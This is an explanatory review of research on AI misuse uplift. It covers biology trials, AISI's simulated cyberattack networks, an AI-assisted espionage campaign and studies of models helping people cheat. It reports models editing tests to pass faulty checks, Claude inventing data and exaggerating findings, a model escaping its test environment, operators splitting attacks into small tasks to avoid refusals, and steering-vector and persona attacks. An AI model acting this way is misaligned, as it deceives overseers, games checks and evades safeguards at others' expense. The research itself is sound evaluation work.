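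The models' advice was also often wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of participants' conversations with the models, and concludes that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. This fits the original finding that, when assembling DNA, the AI group ordered materials sooner but did not get the right ones more often.

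Models that outscored virologists still gave this poor advice, which is consistent with o3 getting more than half of the test questions wrong. A beginner may spend a week acting on a bad suggestion that an expert could recognise and ignore. A model can therefore beat experts on a test and still be an unreliable guide for someone who can't check its answers.

Wrong advice is also a barrier that better models can remove. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice than those from mid-2025, so the null result from 2025 offers little reassurance about current models. However, the new analysis covers only the advice, not how people would use it, and beginners with better advice might still contaminate their cells.

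Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the eight-week trial with newer models. After learning the 2025 result, forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected a repeat in 2026 to find a success rate of only 7% with AI. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, recommends running such a trial about every six months. The original cost \$1.9 million, and four new leading models came out during it.

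### Plans on paper

In some trials, people write plans for an attack and experts assess them. RAND ran an early trial with 15 teams and models from 2023, and found no significant benefit from AI. Anthropic later found notable uplift in its own trials of bioweapons planning, which contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

A larger trial followed in July 2026. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested an unreleased model at Amazon with 527 non-experts, 139 of them in biology. Some planned with the model from the start. Others planned with only the internet, and about half of them later revised their plans with the model's help. An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for new plans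 and for revised ones.

The biology results did not meet this standard. Yet experts rated 19% of the AI-assisted biology plans as equivalent to expert-level instruction, nearly twice the researchers' warning level. A model can thus produce some expert-level material without making people's plans measurably better than they would be with the internet alone. A smaller benefit could also have gone uncounted because the definition of uplift was strict.

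The model did provide material uplift for radiological weapons. Amazon then gave it further safety training and improved its filters. Gupta and colleagues report that when they retested the model, it no longer crossed their thresholds. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the experts' ratings remain predictions of whether the plans would succeed.

### Novices or trained people

All of these trials focus on people with little or no training. Critics argue that this is the wrong group to study first. A trained biologist knows what to ask, notices bad advice and may need help with only one or two steps. Trained people should therefore benefit from a better model sooner than beginners, and a developer that waits for beginners to succeed will be warned late. Past cases have also involved trained people. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, had members with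 graduate degrees, and a senior American biodefence researcher probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

The reply is that beginners are far more numerous. Let $N$ be the number of people in a group, $q$ the share who would attempt an attack and $s$ the chance that an attempt succeeds. The expected number of successful attacks is

$$N \times q \times s.$$

Suppose there are 1,500 untrained people for every trained biologist, and the same share of each group has bad intentions. A biologist's attempt would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed for the two groups to be equally dangerous. That is possible if a beginner's chance is close to zero, and a trained attacker may also do more damage. The two sides are partly answering different questions, because the number of beginners matters for how bad the danger could eventually become, while trained people are more useful for detecting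 it early.

The case for studying trained people is stronger now that models outscore experts on written tests. SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 also supports studying them, because the model usually withheld detailed instructions but still offered general research directions. SecureBio thinks this probably limits how much the model helps novices but could still benefit experienced people, who can work out the details themselves.

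Despite this, no published laboratory trial appears to have measured how much AI helps trained biologists. According to METR's essay, experts are harder to recruit, and success at new research is harder to define. Experts also differ widely in skill, which makes two small groups difficult to compare. Researchers could instead have each scientist do two matched, harmless tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order, and compare that scientist's two results.

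### What scores and trials can establish

Until models matched experts on biology tests, developers could cite low scores as evidence that the models would be of little help with dangerous biology. A high score on the Virology Capabilities Test shows that a model can often choose the right diagnosis when someone presents the problem clearly. That is a good reason to run a laboratory trial, but it doesn't show how the trial will turn out.

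A trial that finds no significant effect still limits how large the effect could plausibly be for the people, models and tasks it studied. In the eight-week trial, AI could plausibly have raised the success rate to as much as 2.6 times the rate without it, so the trial does not prove that AI made no difference. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part.

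A positive trial shows a gain only on the task tested. That gain may not carry over to a laboratory or raise risk in proportion. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to suppose that a future laboratory trial found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without. Under that assumption, the forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The fivefold increase in success rate only slightly more than doubled the estimated risk, because an attacker would need much more than the skills tested in the trial.

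None of these trials separates the effect of a model's reasoning from that of its knowledge. To do that, researchers could give beginners and trained biologists harmless experiments with hidden faults, set the same model to low or high reasoning effort, and count how many attempts each person needs to find and fix the fault. Since the model's knowledge would be the same at both settings, fewer attempts at high effort would be direct evidence of what better diagnosis contributes. Researchers would still need a full laboratory trial to measure how often better diagnosis rescues a failed project.

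## Planning: multi-step cyberattacks

Planning covers a whole project, so it is broader than finding the fault in a failed experiment. It is convenient to test in computer security because researchers can build a simulated company network, let an AI agent attack it without harming anyone, and measure how far the agent gets.

In an attack on a computer network, the attacker gets into one machine, finds a password that works on a second, and continues until she reaches the data she wants. This is much like stealing documents from an office safe. An intruder may know how to open locks, copy keys and use a safe, but she won't get the documents unless she finds out that the safe's code is in the manager's desk and the desk key is at reception. She has to work out this order while inside the building, remember which doors she has tried, and find another way in if the manager has moved the code.

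A model can know the individual techniques and still be bad at ordering them, keeping track of what it has learned, or recovering from failure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) reports in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that many older models soon stopped making progress because they lost track of the situation, could not recover from failures and planned poorly over long tasks.

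### How small failures add up

Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as in one of AISI's simulated networks, and a single failure ends it. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of completing the attack is $p^{32}$:

$$0.95^{32} \approx 0.19, \qquad 0.99^{32} \approx 0.72.$$

If an attack requires 32 steps and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of succeeding at each, about four attacks in five will fail. Cutting the failure rate per step from 5% to 1% nearly quadruples the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

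Recovery has a similar effect. Let $c$ be the share of failures that the attacker notices and can put right, so that she can try the step again with the same chance of success. The chance $s$ of eventually getting past one step is then

$$s = p + (1-p)\,c\,s, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)c}.$$

The following table gives the chance of completing all 32 steps.

| Success on each attempt | No recovery | Recovers from half of failures | Recovers from 80% of failures |
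|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 3% | 18% | 49% |
| 95% | 19% | 44% | 72% |
| 99% | 72% | 85% | 94% |

An attacker who succeeds at 95% of steps and recovers from four out of five failures does as well as one who succeeds at 99% and never recovers. The second attacker would still score higher on a test of single techniques.

The formula overestimates the chance of success when the same mistake recurs. A model that lacks a technique will fail at it however many times it tries. To recover, it has to find a route that avoids that step, which takes more planning than trying again.

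### AISI's simulated networks

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company. The network has about 20 computers in four sections, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to take it over. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the agent starts without any passwords and has to reach a protected database. It starts inside the network, so the test does not cover breaking in.

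AISI counts both complete attacks and the steps a model finishes. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack. It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, so its seven unsuccessful attempts averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack. If AISI had counted only complete attacks, Opus 4.6 would have looked no better than much older models. But the steps vary in difficulty, so finishing half of them does not mean that a model has half the necessary ability.

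AISI then tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in six of ten attempts. If all 32 steps were equally hard, an overall success rate of $S$ would correspond to a success rate of $S^{1/32}$ on each step, including any recovery from mistakes. Three in ten corresponds to 96.3% per step, and six in ten to 98.4%. Improving each step by about two percentage points would therefore double the overall success rate, which helps explain why results on long tasks can jump suddenly. Ten attempts are too few to show that the later version's underlying success rate was twice as high.

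The later version also completed Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure is little evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment.

AISI has since built harder networks. The table shows how many complete attacks the models managed.

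| Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---:|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Doing Life | Mythos 5 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Mythos 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
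| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, nearly completes The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. According to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*, Doing Life has basic protections such as real-time antivirus software. These make it harder than The Last Ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 is no longer Anthropic's most capable model. Kimi K3.1 Pro's comparable performance matters for misuse because anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards.

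Zero Energy is the hardest of these networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and lacks that network's deliberately planted route for an attacker. Having no planted route makes it a better test of planning, since a model can't succeed just by finding a path the designers laid. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the two OpenAI models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, none of which AISI had seen in its earlier networks. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost \$168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost \$429.

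Twelve successes in twelve attempts are still compatible with a true success rate of about 78%. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the result shows their capability but not what a member of the public could get them to do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

Other tests show the same rapid improvement. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026), which introduced a publicly available set of simulated networks, concluded that the best models were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers". The Zero Energy results have made that conclusion out of date, at least for simulated networks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time on complete attacks that require planning, adaptation and recovery, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6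 Sol. In a separate test on real software and hardware, neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category.

### Longer attempts

A model that can recover from failures benefits from working longer. AISI and Irregular gave older and newer models much larger token budgets than usual and found that the newer ones made better use of them. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

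In these tests, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. If a model succeeds at a rate $S_0$ with a budget $B_0$, then over the range tested its rate with budget $B$ is approximately

$$S(B) = S_0 + k \log_2\frac{B}{B_0}.$$

In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so $k$ is about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. On this trend, another doubling to 100 million tokens would raise the success rate to about 35%. A developer that stopped testing at 2 million tokens would conclude that the model almost always fails.

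Each further gain costs twice as much as the last, so Irregular recommends reporting the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure usually falls at first as the budget grows, then rises once most of the extra money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones at about \$85 with Opus 4.6 and \$1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. An attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, but the extra attempts won't help if DeepSeek always gets stuck at the same step.

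### Time horizon

Researchers also measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take people two hours, even if the model finishes them in ten minutes.

METR developed the best-known version for software tasks. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* describes how METR paid people to attempt the tasks, with bonuses for speed or success, and allowed them up to eight hours. METR defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by people who succeeded, then gave the same tasks to twelve models. Leaving out the people who failed may make some difficult tasks seem shorter than they are.

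METR then fits a curve that relates each model's success rate to task length. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for the horizon at success rate $p$:

$$T_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is ten hours, the 80% horizon is 2.5 hours when $\beta$ is 1 and about 38 minutes when $\beta$ is 0.5. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in how far an attacker could rely on them.

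METR originally measured a 50% horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019), 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly two hours for o3. Over the whole period, the horizon doubled about every seven months, a 3.3-fold increase per year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calculates from METR's data that the 80% horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, a 7.2-fold increase per year.

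AISI has its own version of this measure for computer security. It timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that 80% horizons had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. The newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend.

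AISI can't measure a precise horizon for these newer models because its tasks are too short. Only six take experts eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. METR has a similar problem with software tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a forum discussion, includes the prediction that METR may soon be unable to say whether a model's horizon exceeds 200 hours.

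A model can have a long time horizon without being good at planning. People may need eight hours for a task because it is tedious or requires rare knowledge, and AISI's timed tasks are self-contained. Mythos Preview solved all of the longest tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, but a later version with a limit of 100 million still failed four times out of ten at The Last Ones, a simulated network. The Last Ones takes longer than the timed tasks, but it also requires an attacker to carry information from one machine to the next. Time horizon is useful for comparing models and tracking progress, while a simulated network comes closer to testing the planning that an attack requires.

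### An espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and says the Chinese state sponsored the group. It confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

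People chose the targets. Claude then mapped the networks, looked for weaknesses, and wrote and tested programs to exploit them. It collected passwords, worked out which systems each one opened, and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People decided when to move from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use the stolen passwords to go further, and what data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

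Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. This figure measures effort, so it doesn't show who did most of the planning. The group had written software that divided the attack into small tasks, tracked progress and decided when to begin the next phase. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Dividing the work therefore helped make Claude less likely to refuse, and the software also supplied some of the planning and memory that Claude would otherwise have needed. A test of Claude without this software could have underestimated what the group could do.

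Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries. These errors are especially damaging in a long plan, because a model is unlikely to repeat a step it has wrongly counted as a success. The operators had to check Claude's results, so recovery from errors also depended partly on people.

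Some outside security researchers doubted that the AI had worked as independently as Anthropic suggested, and objected that they could not check the evidence. In its report, Anthropic names no victims and gives no technical traces that other investigators could look for in their own networks. It says the 80% to 90% estimate comes from the volume and pattern of requests, but does not show the calculation. Sceptics also saw little new in a campaign that relied on widely available tools and mostly failed. Anthropic agrees that the tools were widely available, but argues that if organising ordinary tools is enough, many more groups could do the same.

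The criticisms are fair, and the campaign is better evidence that criminals and governments will use AI agents this way than of how much the model could have done alone. Later cases are stronger evidence of capability. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that works in cybersecurity, describes a July 2026 incident in which a model escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's working network. No person had misused the model, so this was a different kind of failure, but it showed that a model could complete an attack outside a simulation.

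### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker may need to find a flaw in a program and then work out how to exploit it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, treats these as separate abilities. Finding a flaw is like noticing that a building's back door doesn't close properly. Exploiting it may take several steps in the right order, like working out how to get through that door without it jamming.

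Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Earlier models could rarely exploit a flaw to run any program they chose on the target machine, but Mythos Preview often could.

Epoch AI is less certain about how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to help them secure their software, and in May, 21 major organisations together recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But Anthropic had also offered up to \$100 million in credits for the work, so some of the increase may have come from more searching. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

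The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and reported four others that were not real. This suggests that the older tools had already found most of the detectable flaws in curl, although one unusually well-checked program can't show whether the same is true of other software.

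The abilities to find and exploit flaws also help each other. A model can confirm that a suspected flaw is real by exploiting it, which Epoch AI thinks is partly why Mythos Preview raised relatively few false alarms elsewhere. Some companies also found that it could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Testing only whether a model can find flaws would miss this, and rating each flaw separately would underestimate the danger of the combination.

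### Networks with nobody watching

The best argument against applying AISI's results to real companies is that nobody was defending its test networks. AISI acknowledged in its first evaluation of Mythos Preview that the model faced no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Thesis9 points out that Zero Energy had stronger controls but no security team watching.

Monitoring matters because a failed attempt can alert defenders, who may then shut the attacker out. An attacker who succeeds on 80% of attempts and can retry each of 32 steps without limit will eventually finish if nobody is watching, after eight failures on average. If each failure has a 10% chance of getting her shut out, her chance of finishing falls to 45%. If that risk is 50%, it falls to 2%. Results that depend on many repeated attempts are therefore the least likely to carry over to a well-defended company.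 A model might learn to trigger fewer alarms, but a test that doesn't record alarms can't show whether it would.

The results still matter despite this objection, because many organisations also have nobody watching, and an attacker can choose among them. Even good defences may not be enough when attacks are cheap enough to repeat many times. At GPT-6.2 Astra's typical cost of \$168, \$10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts. If each had only a 2% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success would be about 70%.

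Defenders can use the same planning ability to find a route into their own network and close it before an attacker uses it. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several leading models to examine a copy of its own research platform. The staff found and fixed several problems, including one that let an attacker impersonate other users. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes similar work in the British government. Epoch AI reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks used AI to do the equivalent of a year's testing in under three weeks.

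Defenders have the advantage of knowing their own networks, but they have to repair the weaknesses they find, and small organisations may neither know their networks well nor make the repairs. When attackers gain a capability therefore matters as much as the capability itself. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. Organisations have roughly that long to fix weaknesses that the best closed models can find before attackers can download a similar model and run it without safeguards.

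### What a planning test should report

Testers should report how many attempts they made, how many completed the whole attack, and how far the others got. They should also give success rates at several budgets and the cost per success, and describe any supporting software that did part of the planning. Readers need to know whether safeguards were on, whether the model had a head start, and how many alarms it would have triggered. A single pass rate could leave out all of this, even though developers may use it to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

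The results should also show whether planning caused the failures. AISI points out that when a model gets stuck, its progress record doesn't reveal whether it lacked the technical skill for the next step or couldn't sustain a long plan. Testers could find out by giving the model each step separately, with the earlier steps already done. If the success rates on these separate steps are $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the chance of completing the attack without recovery should be about

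$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n.$$

If the model does much better than this in the full test, it is probably recovering from failures or finding other routes. If it does much worse, it has the techniques but is failing to combine them.

Testers could then repeat the full attack with the correct order of steps supplied. Any improvement would show how much difficulty the model has with planning. To test recovery directly, they could change something halfway through, such as a password the model has already found, and record whether the model notices and how long it takes to find another way.

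## Moral judgement: refusing or helping people who want to cheat

The operators of the espionage campaign told Claude they were testing their targets' defences, presumably because it might have refused an honest request. A model that can break into a network is little use to a thief if it reliably recognises theft and refuses to help. Unlike better deduction or planning, better moral reasoning might therefore make misuse harder. It might also make misuse easier, and there are serious arguments for both views.

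### A safeguard, or something to reverse

Many harmful requests look ordinary. An accountant might ask how to record a payment to a consultant who is a customs officer's brother. To decline, a model has to notice the family connection and see that the payment may be a bribe, even though it is labelled as consulting. A list of forbidden topics would miss this. In a 2026 *Nature* roadmap for testing moral competence, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and several colleagues call for evidence that models reach good answers for good reasons. According to UAB, the university of one co-author, the paper argues that such competence is probably the best evidence that a model will behave well at scale. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) offers some experimental support, reporting that reasoning made three families of open-weight models more honest in moral dilemmas.

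West and Aydin (2024) argue in *The AI Alignment Paradox* that the same understanding creates a weakness. Alignment means training a model to follow its developers' values, and a model can't learn what is good without also learning what is bad. Once training has cleanly separated good and bad from everything else, an attacker may be able to reverse them without affecting the model's other abilities.

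An attacker who has the model's weights could do this from the inside. Let $v(x)$ be the model's internal activity just before it gives a neutral answer to question $x$. West and Aydin's example is a question about Vladimir Putin. The activity before a pro-Putin answer differs by roughly the same amount $c$ whatever the question:

$$v^+(x) \approx v(x) + c.$$

Adding the steering vector $c$ turns neutral answers into pro-Putin ones. The argument is that the better the model distinguishes good from bad, the more accurately such a vector captures the difference.

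An attacker without access to a model's weights can use prompts to push it into a malicious persona. West and Aydin cite research showing that a long enough prompt can amplify any remaining tendency to misbehave. If developers tried to remove that tendency entirely, they would sharpen the model's distinction between good and bad behaviour, which the attacker wants to reverse.

The last route is to change the model's answers rather than the model itself. ChatGPT refused to rewrite a sentence so that it justified Putin's attack on Ukraine, but it readily removed the justification from a slanted sentence. An attacker could collect thousands of pairs of slanted and neutral sentences this way and train a second model to turn the neutral versions back into slanted ones. This would work well for propaganda, but it would be much less useful for instructions that the first model had refused to give,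 since the second model would have nothing to edit.

West and Aydin sketch these attacks but do not compare models with stronger and weaker alignment, so they haven't shown that the weakness grows with alignment. It may not always do so, because training that separates good from bad more cleanly makes the direction between them easier to find but may also put them further apart. An attacker who can only type prompts may then be unable to push the model far enough in that direction, although one who can edit the model can push it as far as necessary.

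### Paying people to report dice rolls

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied both the people who ask for dishonest help and the agents who give it. In the first experiments, participants saw ten dice rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

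Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple program do it. Those who used the program instructed it by writing a rule for each number, choosing example data to train it on, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The table combines two experiments, with 597 and 801 participants, which gave very similar results.

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
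|---|---:|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data | about 50% |
| Set the dial | about 15% |

People who cheat by writing a rule have to spell out the lie, such as "if the roll is 2, report 6", while those who turn a dial towards profit don't. Köbis and colleagues think people cheat more when they can avoid telling the machine exactly what to do, because this lets them avoid seeing themselves as dishonest. The dial figure may overstate cheating, since only one of the seven settings counted as honest, but the main results also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported.

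The programs in these experiments had no moral reasoning, but they had a large effect on how many people tried to cheat. An assessor who tests only the model will therefore miss part of the danger.

### Who obeys a request to cheat

In the next experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for an AI model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, much as with written rules, and there was no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. The human agents refused much more often than the models, even though only the human agents could earn a bonus for doing what the instructions intended.

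Köbis and colleagues then used a tax game in which participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and had to declare their earnings. A 35% tax on declared income went to the Red Cross, so cheating took money from a charity. Participants asked machines to declare slightly less of their income (82.9%) than they asked humans to declare (85.0%).

| Task | Human agents who obeyed requests for full cheating | AI models that obeyed |
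|---|---:|---:|
| Dice | about 40% | about 95% |
| Tax | about 25% | about 60% |

The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. In a separate run of the dice task, Llama obeyed 79% of requests for full cheating and the others obeyed 98%. These figures measure propensity, since reporting ten sixes takes no skill. Models obeyed less often in the tax task, where a charity stood to lose, as one would expect if they give some weight to the ethical stakes. But taxes are also a more familiar moral subject than dice, so the models may have learned more warnings about them.

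The researchers tried to stop the cheating with three short messages. One was a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, another was a reminder that misreporting a roll is dishonest, and the third was a flat prohibition on misreporting. They put each message either in the system prompt, which the company deploying a model controls, or at the end of the user's instructions.

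The prohibition worked best, especially at the end of the user's instructions. In the dice task, GPT-4 became mostly honest with any of the six combinations of message and position, but the other three models still mostly cheated unless the prohibition came at the end. In the tax task, several other messages at the end of the instructions also worked, though not for Llama.

The reminder that misreporting is dishonest told the models what one with poor moral reasoning might have missed. Three of them usually kept cheating in the dice task anyway, so ignorance of right and wrong was probably not the main problem. These models needed an order not to cheat, which a company that sells tax software could add to every request automatically, but a tax cheat who runs an open-weight model will leave it out.

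Nobody appears to have directly repeated the study with newer models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models' complicit responses to illicit instructions across socio-legal contexts*, covered a wider range of crimes but also tested older models. They used court cases in China and the United States to write 5,747 requests for help, covering 269 types of offence. GPT-4o avoided helping with only about 57% of the requests from each country.

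Wang and colleagues also recorded whether each answer warned the user or suggested something lawful. In the Chinese cases, Mistral-3.1 gave suitable warnings or guidance in 58% of its answers but provided illicit help in 67%, so at least a quarter of its answers did both. Llama-3.1 avoided helping in 85% of the American cases but identified the legal risk in only 3%, because it mostly refused without further comment. Reasoning versions of models were sometimes safer than the ordinary versions and sometimes less safe.

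### Good answers, bad conduct

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) asked seven newer models whether they would take dishonest shortcuts and then gave them a chance to take some. Each model first responded to 200 workplace dilemmas that offered an honest option and a shortcut, such as marking a failed software test as skipped. It then attempted 20 small programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. For example, one specification required a program to ignore punctuation when checking for palindromes, but one of the five tests expected the program to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Ozer and Nti counted a model as cheating if it edited the tests or changed its program to pass the faulty one.

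| Model | Chose the shortcut in dilemmas | Cheated in programming tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 120 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 200 | 103 of 120 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 of 200 | 83 of 120 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 2 of 200 | 120 of 120 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus, combined | 63 of 400 | 161 of 240 |

Judged on the dilemmas alone, GPT-5.6 Sol would have looked similar to the two Claude models. The models also usually understood what they were doing. In 97% of the cheating attempts, their written reasoning noted that the test contradicted the specification, and in 34% it described the solution as a hack, hardcoding or cheating.

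The instructions were part of the cause, because they required the model to follow the specification but also said that the task would be accepted when every test passed. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence giving the specification priority and inviting the model to report the conflict, all seven models stopped cheating, with no cases in 280 attempts. No user had asked the models to cheat, so this was not misuse. The experiment is good evidence that a model's stated choices can be a poor guide to its conduct, but weaker evidence about how it would treat a dishonest user.

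Stronger models are not necessarily more or less honest. In AISI research reported by CyberScoop in July 2026, a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability. When users challenged the models about breaking rules, fewer than half of the models said it was wrong.

The dilemmas are also a small test of the alignment paradox. In half of them, Ozer and Nti told the model to assume human impulses such as stress and a drive for self-preservation, which is a mild version of the persona attack. Shortcuts rose from 1 in 700 answers to 64 in 700, but nearly all came from DeepSeek and Qwen. GPT-5.6 gave moral reasons for 88 of its 100 refusals under this instruction and never took a shortcut. DeepSeek and Qwen more often cited the risk of getting caught or looking bad. If the paradox applied here, the model with the firmest moral reasons should have been among the easiest to push into taking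 shortcuts, but it was among the hardest. However, a one-sentence instruction is a weak attack, and these models differ in many ways besides their moral reasoning.

### Scoring moral arguments

In 2023, Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced MACHIAVELLI, an early benchmark of conduct that measures the trade-off between reward and ethical behaviour in text-based games. Agents trained to maximise reward often reached their goals unethically. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) later compared several agents built on a small Llama 2 model. The agent with the most points also committed the most violations, but adding a statement in favour of good behaviour reduced the violations with little loss of points. The games test how an agent acts when wrongdoing is rewarded, but not whether it can explain what is wrong.

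*MoReBench* (2025) tests the explanation. It has 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether an AI research agent should bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Experts, most with doctorates, wrote more than 23,000 criteria for good reasoning about them and gave each a weight from −3 to +3. Another model judges which criteria an answer meets. The paper describes a scale on which a perfect answer gets 100 and the worst possible answer gets 0, which amounts to

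$$100 \times \frac{\sum_j |w_j|\,c_j}{\sum_j |w_j|},$$

where $w_j$ is a criterion's weight and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer does something desirable or avoids something undesirable, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the medicine dilemma had only three criteria: noticing that false reports could harm other patients (+3), suggesting an open appeal for more medicine (+2), and recommending fraud (−3). An answer that noticed the other patients, made no suggestion and avoided fraud would score $100 \times 6/8 = 75$.

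On average, the 14 reasoning models tested, all from 2025, satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about logically weighing considerations against each other. Scores were almost unrelated to the models' results in mathematics or programming, so a developer cannot infer a model's moral reasoning from its general ability.

A high score is weak evidence of whether a model will refuse to help a fraudster. To check that the test was fair, the researchers had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in the same 30 dilemmas. The two sets received almost identical scores, 0.53 and 0.55. That suits a test of reasoning, because thoughtful people disagree about hard cases. But it means a skilful argument for the wrong decision can score as well as one for the right decision, apart from the few criteria about harm. Models that scored well for their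 private reasoning also did not reliably score well for their final answers. Across the models, the correlation between the two scores was 0.47 after correcting for length and 0.21 before.

### From good arguments to moral competence

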